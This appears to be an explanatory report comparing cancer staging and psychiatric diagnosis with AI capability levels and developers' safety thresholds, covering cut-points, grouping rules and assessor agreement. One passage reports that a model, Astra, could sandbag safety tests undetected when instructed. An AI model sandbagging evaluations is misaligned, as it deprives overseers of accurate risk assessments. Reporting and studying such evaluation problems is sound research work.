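# What revisions of cancer staging and psychiatric diagnosis teach about AI capability levels

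## Cancer stages, psychiatric diagnoses and AI capability levels

Cancer staging sorts cancers by how far they have spread, usually into four ordered stages, I to IV. Psychiatric diagnosis sorts mental suffering into named disorders using published lists of symptoms. More recently, researchers, developers and regulators have begun to sort AI systems into capability levels, which rank them by what they can do. Under some schemes, a higher level obliges the developer to add safeguards. The best-known AI schemes date from 2023. Oncologists and psychiatrists have been revising their categories since the mid-twentieth century, and their revisions affect treatment, research and insurance payments. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on how similar the schemes are.

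### What an ordered classification is for

An ordered classification is a set of ranked categories. In cancer staging, stage III is worse than stage II, and everyone who uses the scheme knows in what respect. Such a ranking has several uses at once. It gives doctors a common language, so a surgeon can put three symbols in a letter and an oncologist in another country knows roughly what the surgeon found. Patients and doctors use it for prognosis, the forecast of how the illness will go. Treatment guidelines assign an operation or a drug to each category. Cancer registries use it to compare countries or decades, which works only while the definitions stay the same.

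These uses conflict. Statisticians want definitions that never change, whereas anyone interested in prognosis wants to add each new predictor as researchers find it. *TNM History, Evolution and Milestones*, from the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), which publishes the main staging system, describes this conflict. Certain mutations are associated with better or worse outcomes, but later studies often fail to confirm the early findings, and some of the new tests would be hard to introduce in every country's hospitals. A staging system built on those tests might predict outcomes better in a rich hospital but be useless as a common language.

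*Future Perspectives on the TNM Staging for Lung Cancer* (Rami-Porta, 2021) describes an attempt to refine lung cancer staging. Analysts preparing the 2016 edition of the system found that survival differed with the number of affected lymph node groups in patients whose nodes had been surgically removed and examined by a pathologist. The difference disappeared when they applied the same categories to patients staged before surgery, when staging is less accurate, and the finer categories stayed optional.

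A category can also fail to match the treatment it is supposed to guide. Older editions of the staging system counted cancerous fluid around the lung as part of the primary tumour. But doctors treated patients with this fluid as having advanced disease, and their survival resembled that of patients whose cancer had spread. The seventh edition moved the fluid to the category for spread.

### One tumour, staged by hand

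TNM is a cancer staging system based on the primary tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant metastases (M), which are deposits of the cancer in other parts of the body. One example is a patient with a lung tumour staged under the eighth edition of the rules, published in 2016.

Rami-Porta classifies lung tumours by their widest measurement: up to 1 centimetre is T1a, up to 2 is T1b, up to 3 is T1c, up to 4 is T2a, up to 5 is T2b, up to 7 is T3, and anything larger is T4. A tumour measuring 3.4 centimetres is therefore T2a by size. The sizes that divide the categories are called cut-points, and the one between T1 and T2 is 3 centimetres. The category also depends on which tissues the tumour has invaded. A smaller tumour that has grown into the elastic layer of the membrane covering the lung is also T2a, and one that has invaded the diaphragm is T4 whatever its size.

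Suppose a biopsy finds cancer cells in a lymph node at the root of the same lung but none in the nodes of the central chest, which makes the cancer N1. The N category for lung cancer depends on where the affected nodes are, while for cancers of the digestive tract it depends on how many there are. Scans find no metastases, so the patient is M0. A deposit in the opposite lung would have made it M1a, a single deposit outside the chest M1b, and several M1c.

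To turn the description T2a N1 M0 into a stage, the doctor looks it up in a published table. The table is the grouping rule that this kind of classification needs to combine several separate measurements into one overall rank. T2a N1 M0 is stage IIB. If the tumour measured 5.2 centimetres and everything else were the same, the patient would be T3 N1 M0 and stage IIIA. If the original patient also had one deposit in the brain, the stage would be IVA, regardless of the size of the tumour or the state of the nodes. One bad finding can override two better ones, so the rule does not simply add up the measurements.

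A tumour's stage describes how far it has spread, while its grade describes how abnormal its cells look under a microscope, which is a guide to how aggressively it is likely to behave. A small tumour confined to one place can therefore be high grade. Doctors report the two separately for most cancers, but UICC lists exceptions. Grade counts towards the classification of soft tissue sarcomas, bone tumours and prostate tumours, and blood markers count towards that of testicular cancer. For thyroid cancer, the patient's age counts. Under the eighth edition, a patient younger than 55 with one of the common forms cannot be placed above stage II, even if the cancer has reached distant organs, because such patients usually live for a long time. So "stage" means extent of spread for most cancers, but for a few it means something closer to the patient's outlook.

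Pierre Denoix, a French surgical oncologist at the Institut Gustave-Roussy, developed TNM in a series of articles between 1943 and 1952. UICC then set up a staging committee chaired by Denoix. It issued brochures for one type of tumour at a time (lung cancer's appeared in 1966) and a first general manual in 1968. The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) adopted the same approach but published its own manual in 1977, so two sets of definitions coexisted for some years. UICC dates their unification to 1987. According to Rami-Porta, the two bodies have revised and published their manuals in step since the fifth edition of 1997. The ninth edition appeared in 2025.

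### The DSM, which is only partly graded

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of mental disorders, first published in 1952. The third edition, in 1980, introduced explicit lists of criteria for each disorder. The fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013.

Most diagnoses in DSM-5 are yes-or-no categories. For major depression, it lists nine symptoms, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and thoughts of death. A patient must have at least five of them during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and the clinician must rule out certain other explanations.

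The resulting category is loose. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms. Of these, 29 include neither low mood nor loss of interest, at least one of which is required, so 227 combinations qualify. Two patients with the same diagnosis can share only one symptom. A TNM description is much more specific, since two patients with T2a N1 M0 lung tumours at least have disease in the same places.

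After making the diagnosis, the clinician rates the episode as mild, moderate or severe, based on the number of symptoms, how bad they are and how much they interfere with the patient's life. A few disorders have something closer to a true scale. Alcohol use disorder has eleven criteria, and severity depends only on how many the patient meets: two or three is mild, four or five is moderate, and six or more is severe. But psychiatry has no overall scale that ranks depression below schizophrenia, and nothing that corresponds to the TNM stage table.

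Cancer staging and psychiatric diagnosis also rely on different kinds of evidence. A pathologist can measure a tumour after a surgeon removes it and show that the scan was wrong. Most DSM diagnoses are based on what patients report and how they behave, and there is no laboratory test that could show the clinician was wrong.

### AI scales that describe and AI thresholds that trigger

The AI schemes fall into two families, and what separates them is whether anything has to happen when a system reaches a given rank.

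A descriptive scale only rates how capable a system is. The leading example is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (better than every human) and distinguishes narrow from general systems. They placed ChatGPT and the other leading chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". Those systems could match a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but fell short at most other tasks. The rating did not require any company to do anything differently. Morris and colleagues discuss which risks might arrive with which level, such as job displacement at Level 3, but leave a full analysis to later work.

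A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Before the 2026 revisions, it counted twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Three of the twelve matter most here.

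Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company called these sets of safeguards "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, but the term has not been used consistently. Morris and colleagues describe the ASLs as levels of risk and report that the models of 2023 were at ASL-2, which treats the label as belonging to the model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL Standards are again "technical and operational" measures. An oncologist who used "stage III" for both the tumour and the chemotherapy would cause the same confusion. The company has since completely rewritten the policy, and Anthropic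 (2026) lists version 3.3, of May 2026, as the latest.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and applies them separately to biological and chemical weapons, to cyberattacks and to AI that speeds up AI research. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A Critical model would create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

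OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber ability had consequences for one model, Astra, before anyone had established that the model had crossed it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It then said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

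The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are called Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum ability at which a model could lead to severe harm along some foreseeable path if nobody took precautions. For each level, Google recommends how strongly to secure the model against theft, and it requires a reasoned safety case before wide release. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

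Legislators have chosen something easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Toh and Jain (2026) summarise the rule in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. Toh and Jain call training compute a coarse measure of capability that fits less well as developers learn to get more from the same computation. One advantage is that a developer can work out the figure before training starts.

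One company can use both families at once. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for systems at Level 4 of the Levels of AGI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research. They use the thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework to decide whether a particular model needs protection against misuse.

Levels of AGI is closer in form to cancer staging, because it condenses many measurements into one overall rank. The developers' thresholds are closer to the DSM. Each is a yes-or-no judgement about behaviour against a written description, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity can be met by satisfying either of two conditions. OpenAI and Google also do not combine their risk areas into a single level for the whole model, which is like reporting a cancer's T, N and M categories without assigning an overall stage.

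### A comparison the AI schemes did not invite

Morris and colleagues based their levels on the levels of driving automation, a six-step scale from the engineering society SAE International that describes how much of the driving a car does. They report that Anthropic's first levels were inspired by biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. This helps explain why Anthropic named the safeguards and not the models, since biosafety levels apply to laboratories and a separate list of risk groups ranks the microbes. Neither group based its levels on cancer staging or the DSM, and neither proposed the comparison with medicine that this report uses as a test. Where an AI scheme fails that test, it may simply have been built for another purpose.

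Medicine is still a useful comparison because of its records. Rami-Porta reports that analysts had data on 81,495 patients from 20 countries for the seventh edition of the lung cancer staging rules. AI developers have nothing comparable, since they release a handful of leading models a year. OpenAI also accepts that some of its safeguards must address harms that have not yet happened, so there are no outcomes against which to check the categories for those harms.

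Unlike a tumour, an AI model can also change how it behaves when tested. OpenAI lists among the abilities it is studying "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. Psychiatrists, unlike oncologists, have experience of this problem, because a patient who wants to leave hospital can deny every symptom on the list.

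## How the cut-points and groups are chosen

For lung cancer, a committee of specialists sets the cut-points and the grouping rule by comparing how long patients survive. The psychiatrists who wrote the criteria for depression agreed among themselves on how many symptoms to require. The researchers behind the AGI scales have mostly picked round numbers for the cut-points, and they disagree about the grouping rule or leave it open.

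### Where the lung cancer cases came from

The first stage groups were based on a small series of patients. *New TNM staging in lung cancer (8th edition) and future perspectives* traces them to Mountain, Carr and Anderson, three doctors in the American committee's lung cancer group. They followed 2,155 patients and grouped the T, N and M combinations that had similar outcomes. Clifton Mountain, a thoracic surgeon, managed the database used for every edition from the second to the sixth. According to Rami-Porta, it held 5,319 patients, all from North America, and most of them had had surgery. Surgeons operate mainly on cancers that have not spread far, so the database was least informative about advanced disease.

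In 1996 the British thoracic surgeon Peter Goldstraw proposed an international replacement. The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer (IASLC) set up a staging committee to build it. The evidence grew about fifteenfold from one edition to the next.

| Edition | Source of the cases | Cases submitted | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 6th | Mountain's North American database | – | 5,319 |
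| 7th | 20 countries, diagnosed 1990–2000 | 100,869 | 81,495 |
| 8th | 16 countries, diagnosed 1999–2010 | 94,708 | 77,156 |
| 9th | 25 countries, diagnosed from 2011 | 124,581 | 87,043 |

These totals overstate the evidence behind any single cut-point, because each analysis can use only the cases that record the relevant detail. For the seventh edition, Rami-Porta, Ball and colleagues reported in *The IASLC lung cancer staging project* that 18,198 of the 100,869 patients met the criteria for studying the primary tumour.

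*The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project* (Giroux, Van Schil and colleagues, 2018) explains why so many drop out. Hospitals and registries sent the first international database whatever records they had, none of them designed to answer questions about staging. The committee later offered an electronic form. In the version for the ninth edition, a complete record has 474 fields and takes one or two hours to enter. Only 4,667 of the cases submitted for the eighth edition came in through the electronic system, but their records distinguished one distant metastasis from several, which registries generally did not. They showed that patients with a single metastasis outside the chest did about as well as patients whose cancer had spread only within it, and clearly better than patients with several. The present M1b and M1c categories are based on that finding.

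Lung cancer stages are still based mostly on patients who had surgery. Surgeons had operated on 87% of the cases that *The IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project* (Goldstraw, Chansky and colleagues, 2015) used to build the eighth edition's stages, against 31% of a comparison sample from the US cancer registries. The IASLC patients lived longer than registry patients at the same stage, and adjusting for surgery removed much of the gap. The mix of countries also changes between editions. *Caucasian validation of downstaging from IIB to IIA in T1N1M0 patients* (Cai, Li and Yang, 2024) reports that Asian patients made up 44.0% of the eighth edition's database and 51.4% of the ninth's. A cut-point that best separates the patients in these databases may not be the best one for patients elsewhere.

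### Cutting up tumour size

The analysts look for size cut-points with a running log-rank test. To try out 3 centimetres, they divide the patients into those with tumours up to 3 centimetres and those with larger ones. At each death, they work out how many deaths to expect in each group if size made no difference, given how many patients in each group are still alive. The test statistic is

(O − E)² / V

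where O is the number of deaths in the large-tumour group, E is the number expected there, and V is the variance of the difference between them. Then they try the next size up, and so on along the scale. The highest value marks the size that best separates longer survival from shorter.

A high value means that patients on the two sides of a cut-point fare differently, even if nothing changes abruptly there. In the IASLC data, risk rises with almost every centimetre of tumour size, so many different cut-points would pass the test, and a larger database lets analysts justify more of them. The number of size cut-points rose from one in the sixth edition to four in the seventh and six in the eighth. The ninth kept the eighth edition's T categories.

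| Widest measurement | 6th edition | 7th edition | 8th and 9th editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 cm | T1 | T1a | T1a |
| over 1, up to 2 cm | T1 | T1a | T1b |
| over 2, up to 3 cm | T1 | T1b | T1c |
| over 3, up to 4 cm | T2 | T2a | T2a |
| over 4, up to 5 cm | T2 | T2a | T2b |
| over 5, up to 7 cm | T2 | T2b | T3 |
| over 7 cm | T2 | T3 | T4 |

An 8-centimetre tumour with no other bad features was therefore T2, then T3, then T4. The new data supported the old cut-point at 3 centimetres, which still separates T1 from T2. Because the bands are only a centimetre wide, a small difference in measurement can change the category. Rami-Porta reports that the eighth edition was the first to give any advice on how to measure. For a tumour that looks partly solid and partly hazy on the scan, for example, the radiologist should measure only the solid part.

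The committee also used the size-based categories to classify other features of the tumour, placing each type of invasion in the T category with the most similar survival. Patients whose tumour had grown into the diaphragm did worse than others in T3 and about as badly as those in T4, so the eighth edition moved them to T4. The evidence for some of these moves is thin. For example, the data behind the eighth edition's stages included only 85 patients with diaphragm invasion and no distant metastases.

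### From combinations to stages

Even without distant metastases, seven T categories and four N categories make 28 combinations, too many for a common language. Goldstraw and colleagues describe how the committee reduced them for the eighth edition.

The analysts first set aside a third of the cases for checking. On the rest, a program found the single split by T or N that best separated patients by survival, then split each of the two resulting groups in the same way, and continued until it had a tree of groups. Searching so many possible splits will turn up some that are due to chance, so the analysts reran the program on random resamples of the data to see which splits were important. The tree ended in 13 groups. The table gives each group's hazard ratio (its death rate relative to that of patients with the smallest tumours and no affected nodes) and the stage the committee finally assigned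 it.

| Combination, no distant metastases | Patients | Hazard ratio | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1a N0 | 1,223 | 1.00 | IA1 |
| T1b N0 | 4,140 | 1.55 | IA2 |
| T1c N0 | 3,098 | 2.07 | IA3 |
| T2a N0 | 4,316 | 2.83 | IB |
| T2b N0 | 1,139 | 3.89 | IIA |
| T3 N0 | 1,965 | 5.08 | IIB |
| T1a–T2b N1 | 1,755 | 5.09 | IIB |
| T3 N1 | 558 | 7.56 | IIIA |
| T1a–T2b N2 | 2,226 | 7.82 | IIIA |
| T4 N0–N1 | 2,459 | 10.10 | IIIA |
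| T1a–T2b N3 | 127 | 14.08 | IIIB |
| T3–T4 N2 | 2,229 | 14.34 | IIIB |
| T3–T4 N3 | 676 | 21.73 | IIIC |

The committee, not the program, chose the stages. It drew up several schemes by merging neighbouring rows, then picked one by consensus, weighing its statistical performance against its relevance to clinical practice. Some merges were easy. A large tumour with clean nodes (5.08) and a smaller one with affected nodes at the root of the lung (5.09) carry almost the same risk, so both went into IIB. Other decisions were close. Patients in the T4 N0–N1 row died at 1.29 times the rate of those in the row above, and the committee put both rows in IIIA. T3 N0 patients died at 1.31 times the rate of T2b N0 patients, but the committee kept those two apart as IIB and IIA. The hazard ratios alone cannot explain why only the second gap became a boundary between stages.

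When the analysts tested the scheme on the cases they had set aside, every pair of neighbouring stages differed significantly in survival except IB and IIA in patients staged before surgery, of whom only 183 were in stage IIA. In patients staged before surgery, the new stages explained only slightly more of the variation in survival than the previous edition's did (68.3% versus 67.5%).

### What the ninth edition moved

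The main change in the ninth edition splits N2, which means cancer in the lymph nodes of the central chest on the same side as the tumour. N2a is cancer at one station, a named position on the standard map of lymph nodes, and N2b is cancer at more than one (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Validation of IASLC 9th edition TNM classification for lung cancer*).

Son and colleagues note that counting stations remained optional in the eighth edition, whose detailed node data came mostly from Japan. The difference in survival held up in a broader database, even among patients staged before surgery. *Prognostic impact of stage reclassification and N2 subclassification in the ninth edition* quotes IASLC figures showing that about 42% of N2a patients and 31% of N2b patients were alive after five years.

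The grouping rule then had to change to use the split. *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* lists the results. A T1 tumour with N2a nodes drops from stage IIIA to IIB, and a T3 tumour with N2a nodes drops from IIIB to IIIA. A T2 tumour with N2b nodes rises from IIIA to IIIB. The ninth edition also divides patients with several distant metastases by whether the metastases involve one organ system or more, but all of these patients remain in stage IVB.

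T1 N1, a small tumour with affected nodes at the root of the lung, was stage IIA in the seventh edition, IIB in the eighth, and IIA again in the ninth. In the eighth edition's tree, all T1 and T2 tumours with N1 nodes formed a single group. The ninth edition separated them, leaving T2 N1 in IIB. Stage IIA had previously been small, containing only T2b N0, and Son and colleagues suggest that adding T1 N1 may have helped to distinguish it from IIB. However, Cai and colleagues could not confirm the move in American patients. At the Korean hospital where Son and colleagues work, the new rules changed the stage of 316 of 4,029 surgical patients, about 8%.

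### Why depression takes five symptoms

The rule for major depression also has a cut-point, five symptoms out of nine, but nobody found it by comparing outcomes. In 1972 a group of psychiatrists in St Louis, led by John Feighner, published research criteria that required low mood and five of eight further symptoms for a definite diagnosis. DSM-III, in 1980, required low mood or loss of interest, plus four of eight further symptoms. The 1987 revision combined the symptoms into one list of nine and required five, including low mood or loss of interest. DSM-5 keeps that rule.

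Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-III, later told the psychotherapist James Davies how his group had settled on five symptoms as the minimum for diagnosing depression. They had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a patient should have before they would make the diagnosis. Four seemed too few and six too many, and Spitzer called the choice arbitrary.

The rule of five admits 227 combinations of symptoms. If Spitzer's colleagues had chosen six, 122 combinations would qualify, and if they had chosen four, 318 would. The number of patients would not change in the same proportion, because some combinations are much more common than others.

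Counting symptoms is a grouping rule that gives every symptom the same weight. Apart from the requirement for a core symptom, thoughts of death count as much as poor sleep. Survival data showed the lung committee that some bad features are much worse than others, so it did not simply count them. Psychiatrists have no equivalent of death from lung cancer, an outcome that everyone accepts and anyone can count. They could choose the required number of symptoms that best predicts relapse, disability or response to treatment, but the best number might differ for each outcome, and someone would have to decide which outcome mattered most.

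Even an arbitrary number is useful, because clinicians in Boston and Delhi can both apply the rule of five. Researchers can then compare the results and show that the rule works badly.

### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues set their cut-points as percentiles of human performance. From Level 2 upwards, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English only against people who are literate and fluent in English. The second dimension of their scale is generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

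| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
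| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The cut-points at 50, 90 and 99 are easy to remember, but nothing specific changes for a system or its users between the 89th percentile and the 90th. They are also hard to apply. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Most people cannot draw well, so that is a much lower bar than the 90th percentile of skilled illustrators. They add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write prompts that get the best results from it.

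Morris and colleagues use a separate scale, called levels of autonomy, to describe how much a person hands over to the system. They match each level with the capability that would probably make it workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | – |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
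| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A system capable of a given level of autonomy need not be used at that level. A school might keep a very capable system at Level 0 so that pupils learn to do the work themselves. Oncology likewise separates stage from treatment, and two patients at the same stage can reasonably choose different treatments.

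### How many tasks must a system pass?

Rating a general system also requires a grouping rule, which combines its results on many tasks into one level. Morris and colleagues define a level as the minimum performance over "most" tasks. They decline to specify what share of the tasks in a future benchmark a system would have to pass, though they expect it to be "a very high percentage" and probably less than 100%. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required.

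Suppose an assessor tests a system on ten mental faculties and compares it with skilled adults. Its percentiles are 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 70, 55, 45 and 20. Five faculties meet the threshold for Level 3, and eight meet the threshold for Level 2.

| Faculties that must reach the bar | Level 3 (five do) | Level 2 (eight do) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | Pass | Pass | Level 3, Expert |
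| More than half | Fail | Pass | Level 2, Competent |
| At least 90% | Fail | Fail | Level 1, Emerging |

The same test results can place the system at Expert AGI or at the same level as the chatbots of 2023, depending on the rule used. Morris and colleagues' wording does not settle the level, since "most" tasks suggests Level 2 and "a very high percentage" suggests Level 1. Small changes to the scores or to the list of faculties can also change the level. If the faculty at the 90th percentile fell to the 89th, the system would fall to Level 2 under the most lenient rule. If the assessor removed the two weakest faculties as unimportant, five of the remaining eight would reach the bar for Level 3, and the system would be an Expert under the middle rule as well.

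Morris and colleagues left the share of tasks open for understandable reasons. No benchmark of this kind existed, they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to help design it, and a percentage of an unwritten list of tasks would not mean much. But without a rule for the share, their levels are harder to use than the diagnosis of depression. Two assessors can agree on all ten percentiles and still disagree by two levels, whereas clinicians who agree on a patient's symptoms must also agree on whether there are five of them.

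In September 2026, people argued about whether AGI had arrived without a shared rule for deciding. Three days after OpenAI released Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang, using three criteria that the consultancy had published a year earlier: self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. Forrester judged Astra to be just over the threshold for self-learning and tool-building but weak on collaboration. A consultancy that required clear passes on all three could have used the same evidence to conclude that AGI had not arrived.

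### Adding up the scores

One way to fill the gap is to add up scores across different abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten domains, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

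On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that psychologists had fixed the ten domains in advance, so a developer cannot pass by picking the ones in which its model excels. It treats the weights and the adaptation of the tests to AI as later choices that the theory's long history does not support.

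Those choices affect every score except 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. The definition counts the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two domains. If it counted them as one, scored at the average of the two, GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and they warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall and zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

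Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the adding itself, because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For a chosen number p, one raises each of the ten scores to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s₁<sup>p</sup> + … + s₁₀<sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

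With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. The result becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the weakest score for very large negative values of p. Fourati starts with a figure of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the current version of the definition. The geometric mean gives 16% and the harmonic mean gives 0%.

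The 16% depends heavily on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for GPT-5's zero in memory storage. Without a substitution, the geometric mean would be zero, and a number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8%. The geometric mean also rises sharply when the weakest domain improves. In Fourati's example of a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 in every other domain, the ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

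Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, and supports this by noting that these figures are close to the two models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests, where versions of GPT-5 got between 10% and 18%. Two models and a few hand-picked tests are weak evidence for a grouping rule. The lung committee, by comparison, used 25,911 patients to build its stages and another 12,931 cases to check them.

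### Reporting a profile instead

Google DeepMind's later framework has no overall rank. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris co-wrote, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

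An assessor would first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions kept private so that the system cannot have seen them in training. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, the assessor would plot a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, with an estimate of the uncertainty around each percentage.

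Burnell and colleagues still describe a few reference points, which depend on a system's weakest faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably do poorly on some real tasks. One above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The system in the worked example has two faculties below the median, so it would fall into the weakest group, however high its other eight scores were.

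Burnell and colleagues propose measuring percentiles against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whether or not they have the skill being tested. The Levels of AGI uses a different comparison group, so the two sets of percentiles are not interchangeable. A system could beat 90% of the adults in Burnell and colleagues' sample at translating Portuguese and still be worse than most translators. The top of the scale also depends on the sample size, because in a group of 100 people the 99th percentile depends on only one or two of them. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Level 5 in the Levels of AGI has the same problem, because it requires a system to outperform every human.

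When the framework came out, many of the tests it needs did not exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Better tests would make the percentiles more accurate, but they would not show where the cut-points should go. To decide that, researchers would need to know, for example, which mistakes at work a system at the 40th percentile for planning makes that a system at the 60th does not. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for some kinds of real work, but say researchers have not yet shown this.

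## Whether two assessors assign the same grade

Two assessors can accept the same cut-point and still put the same case on different sides of it, so a case's category depends partly on who assesses it. Psychiatrists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and their trials for DSM-5 come closest to what an AI evaluator would need to do.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree. This percentage overstates reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. If two assessors each picked 5 systems out of 100 at random and called them dangerous, they would still agree on about 90 of the 100.

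Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors judge 100 AI systems against a capability threshold. Both say "above" for 10 systems and "below" for 80. On five of the others only the first assessor says "above", and on the last five only the second does. They agree on 90%. Each says "above" 15% of the time, so by chance both would say "above" for 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, of the systems and "below" for 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%:

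(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

The same 90% agreement can produce very different kappas, depending on how many systems are above the threshold.

| Both say "above" | Both say "below" | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.23 |

In the bottom row, the first assessor puts seven systems above the threshold, and the second agrees on only two of them. A new threshold for a dangerous ability would probably produce similar figures, because few systems would be near it. Two evaluators could then report 90% agreement and still disagree about most of the systems that either considered dangerous.

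### Two clinicians, one patient

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* describes how the American Psychiatric Association tested its draft of DSM-5 at eleven centres, mostly during 2011. The centres enrolled 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of them had two diagnostic interviews, each with a different clinician. The second interview took place between four hours and two weeks after the first, which was long enough for the two diagnoses to be independent but short enough that few patients would have recovered or developed a new disorder.

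The 279 clinicians had only the kind of training that any clinician could get once the manual was published. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then filled in a computerised symptom checklist, without knowing the patients' earlier diagnoses.

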